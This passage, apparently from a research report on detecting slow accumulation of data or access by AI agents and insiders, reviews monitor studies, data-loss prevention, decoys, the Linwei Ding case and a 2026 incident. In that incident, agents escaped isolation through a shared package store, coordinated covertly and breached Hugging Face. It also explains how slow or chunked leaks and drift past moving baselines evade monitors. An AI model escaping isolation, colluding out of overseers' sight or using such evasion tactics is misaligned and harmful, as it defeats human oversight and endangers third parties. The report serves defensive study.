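Brown and colleagues then built a stateful monitor that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old they are, and uses a language model to judge them together. With Llama-3-70B, a large general-purpose model, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the much smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The monitor therefore needs a model that can connect the requests, as well as a way to keep the right ones.

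The study doesn't give a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which an organisation would need to know. As a rough conversion, if the scores of harmful and harmless users both followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.86 would mean catching about 21% of harmful users at a false-positive rate of 1%. That detection rate may be useful for choosing which accounts to examine, but it is too low to rely on.

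A few harmful requests were even harder to detect when mixed with many harmless ones. A simpler monitor that kept only the latest requests failed to detect them, and the false-positive rate of every classifier in the study rose considerably. A memory of 30 requests is also limited, because if a user makes 400 requests and 1% are harmful, at least 26 of the 30 stored requests will be harmless.

Some features of the test favoured the monitor. Its classifier had trained on a fifth of the requests from the same attacks, and the monitor could link all of a user's requests. But the harmless users also asked about hazardous biology, so they were harder to distinguish from attackers than most real users would be.

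These attackers asked questions and didn't use tools. *Hidden in Plain Sight* introduces a test set for agents that receive harmful tasks in harmless-looking pieces. According to the paper, recent agent benchmarks don't explicitly capture this kind of misuse, even when they involve many turns and tools.

### Short sequences of files, permissions and facts

Payment companies look for fraud in sequences of transactions, because each payment may look normal on its own. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, apply this idea to agents. Their detector combines 180 small decision trees and uses 42 features of a session, such as whether an email recipient is new and how many turns pass between the agent reading sensitive data and messaging an outsider.

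Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 interactions from templates and held out 2,400 for testing, half of them attacks. Two of their four attack patterns resemble the accumulation of data or access. In split exfiltration, the agent reads a sensitive file in one turn and emails an outsider in the next. In privilege drift, it moves from low-risk to high-risk tools over four turns.

The detector stopped 92% of the attacks before they caused harm. A classifier that read the last three turns stopped 77%, and one that read only the current prompt stopped 15%. Each check took the detector 4.6 milliseconds, compared with 43 for the classifiers, which used a language model. In a separate comparison, removing the features that track behaviour across turns cut the share of attacks stopped from 94% to 76%.

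When the detector checked unfinished sessions turn by turn, it flagged 66% of those that belonged to attacks. This figure is lower partly because an attack session counted as an attack from its first turn, before the agent had done anything suspicious. One flag in ten was wrong, even though half of the test interactions were attacks.

These results mostly show that the detector recognises the patterns it was built for. For example, privilege drift is a steady rise in the risk of the agent's tools, and one of the detector's features directly measures this. The attacks are also very short. Catching a read followed by an email one turn later tests whether the detector can detect a combination of actions rather than slow accumulation.

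Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tried to measure the accumulation of partial facts. Their monitor keeps a profile of each person or organisation that comes up in a conversation. A person's profile might have places for a name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. Each fact that the model discloses adds weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. The accumulation score is

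Σ w<sub>k</sub>a<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup> / Σ w<sub>k</sub><sup>max</sup>,

where w<sub>k</sub> is the weight disclosed about subject *k*, w<sub>k</sub><sup>max</sup> is the most that could be disclosed, and a<sub>k</sub> is the share of the profile that is complete. Squaring this share means that half a profile counts for only a quarter as much per unit of weight as a full one. The score therefore rises faster as the pieces come together, which is the point of the aggregation problem.

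Mishra and colleagues combined this score with two others, which measured how far the conversation had moved from its original topic and whether the model was refusing less often. They tested the combination on conversations with eight user turns, pairing each harmful conversation with a harmless one on a similar topic.

The accumulation score didn't work well and could be higher for harmless conversations. Many of the harmless twins were about famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, whose names the software recognised more readily than those of the fictional targets. With preset weights, the combined score had an AUC of about 0.60. On a later version with five types of attack, tuning the weights raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.78, but put 95% of the weight on declining refusals and 5% on accumulation. The refusal score is also hard to interpret, because it relied on keywords that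 agreed with Llama Guard on just 11.5% of 200 turns.

A small neural network trained on these and other features did much better, reaching an AUC of 0.919 on 972 conversations in which people had written the attacks, although it had trained only on synthetic ones. But Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier that reads the whole conversation, reached 0.997 on the same data. When Mishra and colleagues left one type of attack out of training and tested on that type, the network's average AUC was only about 0.65.

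A monitor can read all of a conversation that lasts a few turns, but when an agent takes thousands of steps a day, the monitor has to summarise the steps or select which ones to read. The evidence that profiles of partial facts work is still poor.

### Monitors tested on ordinary failure

Monitors that warn when an agent is about to fail and monitors that warn of slow accumulation of data or access both read a trajectory as it grows, and both can interrupt good work by mistake. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) developed a method for controlling such mistakes when the failure is a wrong final answer.

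E-valuator uses scores from another model, which rates the agent's progress after each step. It learns how many times more probable a sequence of scores is in failed runs than in successful ones. It then finds the highest value this ratio reached in each successful run of a calibration sample, and sets the alarm threshold so that few successful runs would ever cross it.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues allowed false alarms in up to 40% of successful runs. E-valuator caught 78% of the wrong answers with a false-alarm rate of 31%. A simple cutoff on the original scores caught 84%, but its false-alarm rate was 60%. On a set of mathematics problems, with the false-alarm limit set to 30%, E-valuator ended failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods.

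A variant that used the standard e-process threshold instead of a calibrated one had a false-alarm rate of 41% on HotpotQA, just over the limit. The standard threshold is valid only if the ratio is exact, but here the ratio was an estimate. An e-process's theoretical guarantee can therefore fail when the monitor has to learn what normal and abnormal behaviour look like.

Limits of 30% and 40% may be acceptable for saving computing time, but they are far too high for a security alarm. Stricter limits require much more data. To set a threshold, E-valuator needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful runs, where α is the target false-alarm rate and δ is the chance that the calibration misses this target. If the total limit is split between α and δ as in the experiments, a limit of 1% requires 765 successful runs, and a limit of 0.01% requires about 128,000. The method also needs failed runs to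 learn from, and few organisations have many confirmed cases of slow accumulation. Sadhuka and colleagues mention detecting unsafe trajectories only as a future use.

A sequential test isn't always worth the added complexity. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found that a calibrated threshold on a model's safety score was competitive with sequential tests on mathematical reasoning and attack prompts. This is plausible when a single output can give strong evidence of a problem, but it is less likely to hold when an agent gathers data or access slowly and each step gives almost no evidence.

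In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) applied CUSUM to agents that got stuck in loops, hit repeated tool errors, changed goals or received corrupted data. The main monitor learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's text, tool use and other features. It then compares each prediction with what happens and adds up unusually large errors. Dubey collected 2,823 runs and deliberately introduced most of the faults.

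Depending on the dataset, the monitor detected 48–100% of loops but at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document. In one comparison, it raised false alarms in 11 of 63 healthy runs. On ATBench, a set of safe and unsafe agent runs compiled by other researchers, it flagged 51% of the runs in which an agent took actions with excessive privileges. This result is the closest to detecting accumulated access, but it concerns agents using too much access rather than how they got it.

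Dubey compared CUSUM, which carries evidence forward from step to step, with a detector that had no memory. CUSUM's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when no more than three steps remained after a fault, and 40 points higher when nine or more remained. Tests with only a few turns may therefore understate the value of memory for a long-running agent.

The baseline was much less robust. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on another with the same tasks and tools, it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs and had an AUC of 0.53. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUC to 0.885. An organisation that changes its agent's model may therefore need a new baseline, and if the agent is already accumulating data or access during recalibration, that behaviour could be included in the baseline as normal.

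A monitor with a good AUC can still be a poor alarm. On a benchmark from another project, the monitor had an AUC of 0.745, but with the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught only 4.8% of failures, which is no better than flagging runs at random.

### Slow drift and moving baselines

Dubey found that slow goal drift escaped every monitor that relied on each step being surprising, including CUSUM, which is usually good at detecting small, lasting changes. These monitors predict each step from recent ones, so when an agent moves away from its task gradually, each step is close to the prediction. The errors stay within CUSUM's allowance, and their total never builds up. Abrupt goal changes were much easier to detect, with detection rates of 66–86% on four of five datasets. Comparing the whole trajectory with itself could detect slow drift, but only weakly.

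The monitor in the running example avoids this problem because it knows the original 1% rate and compares every step with it. A monitor that learns from recent behaviour has no fixed baseline. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested both approaches in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, using a simulation in which five agents asked one another questions. The answers to some of these questions changed over time. The monitor summarised the group's behaviour as one number and raised an alarm when that number moved too far from its usual range.

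With a fixed baseline, the monitor repeatedly raised false alarms as the agents learned new answers. A baseline that covered only the latest 200 rounds avoided most of these. Helm and colleagues then made one agent give a useless answer increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. The monitor clearly detected this change when it took 10 rounds. When it took 800 rounds, the baseline shifted as the agent changed, and the monitored number mostly stayed within its limits. The other agents' accuracy declined slowly and ended up lower than after the 10-round change.

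Helm and colleagues then simulated the 800-round attack, a 100-round attack and no attack 100 times each, replacing the language model with a simple program to reduce costs. With a threshold of five standard deviations, the 800-round attack was almost indistinguishable from no attack.

They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, why a moving baseline has this weakness. After a sudden lasting change, the monitor is more likely than before to raise an alarm, but only until its baseline consists entirely of new behaviour. If the change is gradual enough, the chance of an alarm barely rises. The total shift an attacker can achieve this way is limited, and reaching a given shift reliably may require several hostile agents. CUSUM doesn't solve the problem if its baseline also moves.

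This experiment measures slow change in what agents say, not in how they gather data or access, but the same thing could happen to a count of restricted records. Helm and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that every monitor must either flag some legitimate learning or miss some slow attacks.

Separate baselines for different kinds of task could soften the trade-off, because the monitor would then switch baselines only when the agent's assignment changed.

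### How the tests compare with real work

The studies differ in what they count as a problem and in how long they let it develop.

| Study | What it measures | Length | Attacker's adaptation | Harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and Revankar | Slow leak of credentials | 20 turns | None | 1,000 prompts |
| Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues | Slow leak from a server | 250 replies | One attacker knows the seed and leaks at near-ties | Replies to real users' prompts |
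| Brown and colleagues | Split harmful tasks | 10–400 requests | Mixes in harmless requests | Other biology requests |
| Yu and colleagues | Short combinations of actions | 2–4 turns per attack | None | Templates |
| Mishra and colleagues | Conversations that become harmful | Mostly 8 turns | Preset variations | Mostly synthetic twins |
| Sadhuka and colleagues | Wrong answers | One task | No attacker | Successful runs on test questions |
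| Dubey | Ordinary failure | One task | No attacker in the main tests | Healthy runs |
| Helm and colleagues | Slow change in behaviour | Attack develops over up to 800 rounds | Preset slow change | Simulated agents |

Only the leaks from conversations and servers resemble slow gathering, but even they provide evidence much faster than the running example. The e-process for model servers raised an alarm once it had 5.3 units of evidence, the logarithm of 200. It caught the attacker who didn't know the seed in 6 to 14 replies, so each reply provided about 0.4 to 0.9 units on average. A step in the running example provides 0.0039 units, roughly 100 to 200 times less. A 20-turn session there would average 0.2 restricted records before the change and 0.4 after it, so no monitor could reliably tell the two apart.

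Detection usually became harder when the attacker had a way to blend in. When the attacker knew the seed, most of the slowest leaks from the server went undetected, and harmless requests helped hide split tasks. The leaking conversations and the fraud-like attack patterns were fixed in advance, and no one tried to rewrite them to lower the monitor's score. Their detection rates of 90% and 92% would therefore probably be lower against an attacker who understands the monitor. Singh's experiments are more realistic in this respect because the attacker could see the monitor's current evidence, but they counted rule violations rather than data gathered.

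Harmless test data can make a detector look worse or better than it is. The famous names in the harmless twins made one accumulation score look worse than it might be in an office. In another collection that Mishra and colleagues examined, every harmful conversation had three user turns and every harmless one had a single turn, so a program that only counted turns would have had a perfect score.

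None of the harmless datasets is large enough to confirm a very low false-alarm rate for long-running agents. If a monitor raises no false alarms in *n* independent harmless steps, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Confirming a rate as low as one per million steps would take about three million harmless steps without a false alarm, and more if files arrive in bursts, because the steps would not be independent.

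A better test would start with several months of logs from agents doing real work. Researchers could add reads of restricted records at known rates, choose files that fit the agent's assignments, and measure how many excess records the agent collects before the monitor raises an alarm. They could then let an attacker who knows how the monitor works choose the pace and the files. The added reads would still be artificial, but the baseline would include the bursts of activity, new assignments and software updates that make ordinary work hard to distinguish from slow accumulation.

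## Data-loss prevention in organisations

Employers were trying to detect slow leaks by people long before they had AI agents to monitor. Their main tool is data-loss prevention (DLP), the rules and software that detect or block sensitive data leaving an organisation's control. Most DLP rules check each transfer separately, so a leak spread over many small transfers can pass them all. Some products also track what each person has sent over time. Microsoft's version compares users over 30 days, and with some settings it doesn't start scoring a user until another rule has raised an alarm.

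### How DLP checks a transfer

An organisation first has to classify its data. Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies*, part of the documentation for its Purview security tools, describes several ways to do this. Software can recognise patterns such as credit card numbers, files can carry sensitivity labels, and an administrator can mark a whole document site as a priority. Pattern matching doesn't solve the aggregation problem, because entries that are harmless on their own match no pattern.

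The software then monitors the routes by which data can leave, such as email, web uploads, cloud storage and USB drives. A list of approved programs gives little protection here. Cisco Talos' *Everyday tools, extraordinary crimes* finds that many modern data thefts use legitimate, widely installed tools, and it recommends combining records from computers, networks and cloud services and adding up transfers over time. An agent that gradually copies records into its own notes hasn't sent anything out yet, so DLP may have nothing to check until the collection is complete.

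Data-loss prevention software compares outgoing content with what the organisation wants to protect. It may look for patterns or for fingerprints of particular documents. To make a fingerprint, a program can split a document into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and store a hash (a short code computed from the text) of each run. It then does the same with outgoing messages and counts the matches. A 1,000-word document has 993 runs, and a 100-word excerpt contains 93 of them, about 9%. If the rule requires a 30% match, the excerpt passes, and ten such excerpts contain nearly the whole document. A stricter rule would catch the excerpts but also flag any message that shares a standard legal notice with the document. A good paraphrase may contain none of the original runs and so pass at any setting.

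A volume threshold is supposed to catch what content matching misses. MITRE's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017), an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes how intruders stay below such thresholds by sending data in small pieces. The hacking group APT28 split stolen archives into pieces of less than 1 MB, so a gigabyte would take about a thousand transfers. The malware Helminth put up to 23 bytes in each DNS query, so a megabyte would take more than 43,000 queries. The cap in the DNS study applies to a day's total, so it would flag a computer after roughly 180 such queries to one domain.

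MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Data Transfer Size Limits and Chunked Exfiltration* recommends searching for programs that repeatedly send pieces of data of similar size, with 5% as an example tolerance. This should work against simple malware, but LunarWeb, a program in MITRE's catalogue, sends pieces of random size between 384 and 512 KB. If every size in that range is equally likely, only about 35% of the pieces fall within 5% of the midpoint. Regularity is an even weaker clue for agents, because many of them check a mailbox or database every few minutes as part of their job, and a leak spread over ordinary reports needn't be regular.

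When a rule matches, the system blocks the transfer or alerts an analyst. The alert usually concerns the transfer that triggered it, so even after a correct alert, most of a slow leak can go undiscovered unless someone also checks what the same user sent in earlier months.

### Adding memory

The simplest record of past behaviour is a baseline of each user's normal activity. *Insider Risk Management*, Texas A&M University's staff guide to the Microsoft tools, gives the example of someone who suddenly downloads ten times their normal volume of files. A rule that triggers only at a tenfold rise would almost never flag an agent that doubled its rate.

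Purview's cumulative exfiltration detection is better suited to detecting slow accumulation. It adds up several kinds of outgoing activity, such as sharing files, and flags a user whose total exceeds the organisation's normal amount for the past 30 days. Microsoft's examples include a departing employee who takes data slowly over several days. The result feeds into a risk score, which is higher if the files come from a priority site or carry certain labels.

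By default, Purview compares each user with the whole organisation. It can also compare users with three types of peer group: people who use similar document sites, people close to them in the management hierarchy, and people with similar job titles. This is sensible because a sales team sends far more files to outsiders than an accounts team does.

Comparing users with their peers can still miss large leaks, because people within a peer group vary. Suppose people in one department share 200 files a month on average, with a standard deviation of 60, and an alarm requires a total three standard deviations above the average. Someone who normally shares 200 files can leak almost 180 more every month without triggering the alarm, or more than 2,000 a year, and someone who normally shares 80 can leak almost 300 a month. The undetected total grows in proportion to time, as it does with a monitor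 that resets after each session. A longer window wouldn't help much if the spread reflects lasting differences between people's jobs, since those differences don't average out. Comparing users with their own past would remove those differences, so both comparisons are worth using.

Cumulative detection is on by default in four of Microsoft Purview's policy templates, one for data theft by departing users and three for data leaks. But it counts only the indicators that an administrator has selected, and Microsoft leaves all global indicators off by default. If an organisation selects email but not cloud uploads, the total will omit cloud uploads.

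Purview also assigns no risk scores under a policy until a triggering event occurs. For departing employees, the trigger can be a notice from the personnel system. For data leaks, it can be a high-severity DLP alert, but then the stateful monitor starts only after a rule for single transfers has raised an alarm, and a slow leak may never cause one. Administrators can instead choose any exfiltration activity as the trigger, which works better for catching slow leaks but probably means scoring many more people.

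Microsoft (2024) also announced that cumulative detection would stop scoring activity it had already detected, which spares analysts from seeing the same files twice. However, if an analyst wrongly dismisses the first alert, the files behind it may no longer count towards the next one.

Purview's sequence detection looks for risky actions taken in order, such as downloading files, renaming them, sending them out and deleting the copies. It connects the steps by file name, so it can follow a file through the company's systems, but it may miss text copied into a new document, which has a different name.

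### Decoy records

A decoy is a fake record that no legitimate task should need, such as a customer who doesn't exist. Reading one is strong evidence of improper data gathering, even if the agent spreads its reads over a long time. Working that slowly can keep an agent under any threshold on volume or rate.

If one in 200 restricted records is a decoy and an agent picks its excess records at random, the 520 excess records that a statistical test could miss in a million steps have a 93% chance of including at least one decoy, however slowly the agent reads them. Splitting the work among 100 agents doesn't change the expected number of decoys read, which depends only on how many records the agents read in total. This assumes that the alarm goes off when an agent reads a decoy, not only when the decoy appears in an agent's output, as with Chauhan and Revankar's fake credentials.

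However, an agent that follows customer names from real emails may never come across an invented customer, because it doesn't pick records at random. Legitimate work can also touch decoys. For example, a query for the average account balance reads every row, so the organisation must exclude decoys from such queries or it will get a false alarm and a slightly wrong average. If the agent can read the list of exclusions, it can identify every decoy. Decoys therefore suit records that people and agents look up one at a time, and are much less useful in tables that agents routinely process in bulk.

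### Testing insider detection

Measuring how well these tools detect insiders is difficult because companies keep their logs private and confirmed cases are rare. The PRODIGAL project, which Senator and colleagues described in 2013, used real logs of computer activity at a company. A red team, playing the part of attackers, supplied the malicious cases for the detectors to find. Many later studies use Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division synthetic logs, in which a program generates both the employees and the insiders.

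PRODIGAL is the better design for estimating false alarms because its background data is real. Its detectors processed the actual activity of the company's employees, including odd but innocent behaviour that nobody would think to simulate. The inserted cases are weaker evidence because they reflect how a red team expects insiders to behave.

Synthetic employees tend to be too regular, which makes a detector look better than it is. Suppose a program draws each employee's daily number of files from a Poisson distribution with an average of 20. The standard deviation is then about 4.5, so a day with 40 files is more than four standard deviations above average. A real employee with the same average might have quiet weeks and hectic deadlines, with a standard deviation of 15. For that employee, a day with 40 files would be only 1.3 standard deviations above average and would deserve no attention.

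Splitting one insider's days between the training and test sets can add to the problem, because a detector can learn to recognise that simulated person. It may also learn a quirk of the program that wrote the attack. Testing on new insiders and new types of attack reduces both effects. A high score on synthetic logs is therefore best read as an upper bound on the detector's performance in a real company, and it gives very little information about the false-alarm rate there.

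### The Linwei Ding case

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, documents in unusual detail a slow leak past working controls. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train AI models. Ding's job gave him permission to read this kind of material, so access control alone couldn't have stopped him.

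Google had many of the controls that DLP guides recommend. Its DLP system monitored and logged certain transfers, and its network logs recorded uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Automated tools and human analysts regularly reviewed login and building-access data. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another, the system alerted the security team. Only employees who needed the most sensitive files for their work could read them.

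Ding copied text from the source files into a note-taking application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. The indictment states that this method helped him evade immediate detection. It doesn't claim that he chose his pace to stay below a threshold. The case is therefore better evidence about the limits of checking files as they leave the organisation than about volume thresholds.

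Even so, the pace was slow. More than 1,000 files in 346 days is about three a day, or roughly 90 every 30 days if he spread them evenly. Whether a cumulative count would have flagged him depends on what it counted. Ninety files might not stand out among all the documents an engineer handles in a month, but 90 uploads of work documents to a personal account probably would, because most of his colleagues had little reason to make any.

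The first uploads Google detected were a later, much smaller set that Ding made to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. On 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had deleted all copies, and he didn't mention the earlier uploads. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

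Google discovered the main leak through a tip from outside its monitoring system. On about 29 December, it learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. This was 587 days after the first of these uploads and almost eight months after the last. The evidence was already in Google's logs, but the indictment describes no search of his full history after the alert in early December. A policy triggered by his resignation would have needed to cover activity from nearly eight months earlier to catch even the last of the main uploads.

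Investigators then found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge on three days in December when Ding was in China. The scans made Ding appear to be at the office, which shows that even a complete log can attribute an action to the wrong person.

Prosecutors' estimate of the leak also grew. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) listed more than 500 files, half the number in the later version of the indictment. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the stolen material at more than two thousand pages and says he downloaded it to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

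In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Ding was sentenced to one year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He has appealed, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

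Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's ruling, which described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still went undiscovered for 19 months at a company with extensive logging, which should worry defenders.

### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Control AC-23 covers data mining, which here means extracting information from a database through large numbers of queries. An organisation that adopts the control chooses which databases to cover and how to detect and protect against unauthorised mining, for instance by limiting the number and frequency of queries or by alerting staff to unusual ones. A limit on frequency slows an agent down but doesn't cap what it can collect over a year, so an organisation could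 adopt the control and still have no defence against an agent that collects data slowly.

NIST is also preparing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project began in 2025 as overlays for AI systems. NIST renamed it in October 2026 after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Two of the project's five proposed use cases are single agents and groups of agents. Its detailed, downloadable outline covers predictive AI, so the project gives federal agencies little guidance yet on monitoring an agent's running total.

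An addendum to the Australian Government's technical standard for AI goes further by requiring agencies to continuously monitor individual agents and their interactions with their environment. It suggests watching each agent's sequence of actions, its tool use, leaks from its memory and whether it stays within its permitted scope. It also recommends a "control tower", a central system that tracks which agents are running and collects data on them in real time.

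A control tower could link activity across agents, which separate monitors don't do. However, the addendum doesn't suggest keeping a running total of the data an agent has read or the access it has gained. An agency could follow its suggestions closely and still check only whether each action was within scope, as each action usually is when an agent accumulates data or access slowly.

### From employees to agents

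DLP for employees relies on each account belonging to one person. This is often not true of agents, because several may share a service account, a login that belongs to a program. Suppose 50 agents share an account and one of them doubles its rate of restricted reads from 1% to 2%. The account's overall rate rises only to 1.02%. With the same threshold as before, CUSUM would need about 137,000 steps by that agent to detect the change, compared with 3,530 if the agent had its own log. By then it would have collected about 1,400 excess records rather than 35. Giving each agent its own identifier takes little effort and would avoid most of that loss.

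AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data to establish a baseline for each agent. An organisation that starts a new agent for every task and shuts it down an hour later will never have that much data on any of them. It should instead keep the baseline and the running total for something that lasts longer than the agent, such as the job, the operator or the data source.

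Agents' workloads also change faster than employees' do, because an operator can give an agent ten times as much work overnight. Comparing each run with its peers could be a good way to handle this. If a company runs the same invoice agent 500 times a week, with the same model and instructions, each run has hundreds of peers that are far more alike than any two employees, and the monitor can compare how many records each run reads per finished invoice.

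Agents that share a model and instructions can also share a fault, which comparing them with each other may miss. If a software update makes every invoice agent read entire customer files, or if they all retrieve the same planted command, the group's average shifts and no single agent stands out. A company's human accountants, by contrast, are unlikely to all start copying files on the same morning. Peer comparisons for agents therefore also need a historical baseline.

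That baseline shouldn't follow only recent behaviour. AWS warns that fixed thresholds miss gradual drift, and it recommends rolling baselines, updated weekly for agents that are still changing and monthly or less often for stable ones. This keeps legitimate changes from causing repeated alarms, but it introduces the weakness Helm and colleagues found in moving baselines. If an alarm requires a 20% rise over the previous week, an agent whose rate rises by 10% a week can double it in about seven weeks and increase it tenfold in less than six months. An organisation could also keep the original baseline and replace it only after a documented change, such as a new model or assignment. AWS already recommends comparing anomalies with such changes. The measures it suggests include how often an agent uses each tool and how many tasks it completes, so an organisation would have to add its own count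 of sensitive records.

Fingerprinting is much less useful for agents than for employees, because an agent may paraphrase everything it reads as part of its normal work, whereas an employee who wants to disguise a document has to rewrite it. A better approach is to count the confidential passages an agent reads. Zhang and colleagues recommend logging the identifiers of retrieved documents and hashes of the retrieved passages, mainly to spot planted commands. The same log would show which confidential passages an agent had read before it wrote a summary, however much it changed the wording. It can't show how much of them the summary reveals, so the count will overstate some leaks.

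Agents can also have much narrower jobs than employees. An engineer at Google may have good reasons to read thousands of documents that nobody could list in advance. But an organisation can often list the tables, recipients and tools that an invoice agent needs and treat everything else as an exception. If its agents have their own accounts, it may be able to set stricter limits for them than for employees, since Microsoft lets administrators tailor indicators to different sets of users. The advantage is smaller for general-purpose assistants, whose jobs may be as broad as those of the people they work for.

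Fuller logs should help most after an alarm. Google's investigators questioned Ding about some of his uploads, but they searched his network history only three weeks later, after a tip about an investor event. If an agent has a stable identifier, software could run that search after every alarm and add up everything the agent has read and sent since its first day. The organisation would have to keep logs for long enough to do this. In Ding's case, a year of logs would not have gone back to the first uploads.

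## Incidents in which small steps added up

Google's monitoring detected none of Linwei Ding's main uploads as he made them. In 2026, OpenAI received alerts about its own agents, but staff investigated each alert separately, and nobody connected the alerts until the agents had broken into another company.

That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent model built for internal research on ExploitGym, which measures whether models can exploit software flaws. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on isolated computing environments to keep the agents off the internet. The agents could still fetch software packages from a shared internal store, which ran a product called Artifactory. They used the store as a message board and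 later as a route to the internet.

### Four signals in eight weeks

Agents first wrote a file of their own to the store on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they could do this without exploiting a software flaw.

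The first signal came around 26 May, when agents found a way to reach the internet through the store. An internal team noticed unauthorized internet access and an agent using the message board, but OpenAI doesn't describe any response.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the store. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a search for services that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

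The agents' heavy use made the store unavailable late on 4 July, which set off another alert on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised account and other changes that revealed an administrator-level compromise. OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and put a rebuilt store into service. Eight days after the earlier responders had found the message board, the leaders responsible for detection and response were still unaware of its existence or importance. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

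Agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight (UTC) on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next day, an agent obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, and these were on the board 26 minutes later. By 13 July, agents had run commands on 41 of the company's dataset-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its computers and downloaded four private code repositories.

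OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. The fourth signal came on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests concerning accounts and permissions, which came from a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

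On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had saved in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. It had also seen the same account in its own investigation, and this match connected the two inquiries nine days after the breach began.

Adding up evidence from one signal to the next could have helped even if each early signal was weak. If each of the first three signals was ten times as probable when agents were building up access as when they weren't, each would add ln 10, or 2.3 units, of evidence. Staff who needed 5 units to halt a run would dismiss each signal if they judged it alone, but if they kept a running total, they would halt the run on 5 July, when it reached 6.9. The true total might be lower, because the signals all involved the same store and so weren't fully independent. But the responders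 of 27 June had much better evidence than this calculation assumes, because they had already found the message board.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its own account is the only detailed record of how it handled the alerts, because the independent investigation of the incident didn't cover that.

### What built up between runs

The attack was fast and noisy. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. Most of them "went nowhere", according to the company's technical timeline, as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that the agents also left encryption keys behind and repeated actions that had already worked.

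Many individual steps were also plainly wrong. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI had a model review the agents' recorded tool calls one at a time. The model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether a monitor could catch an agent whose steps each look acceptable on their own.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how access can grow across runs that a monitor treats as separate. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the agents involved in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in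 the attack.

The agents divided the work. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. An agent could therefore use a credential it had never searched for, and a separate total of what each run had gathered would have missed most of what the group held.

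METR's investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. To analyse this material, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they warn were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions.

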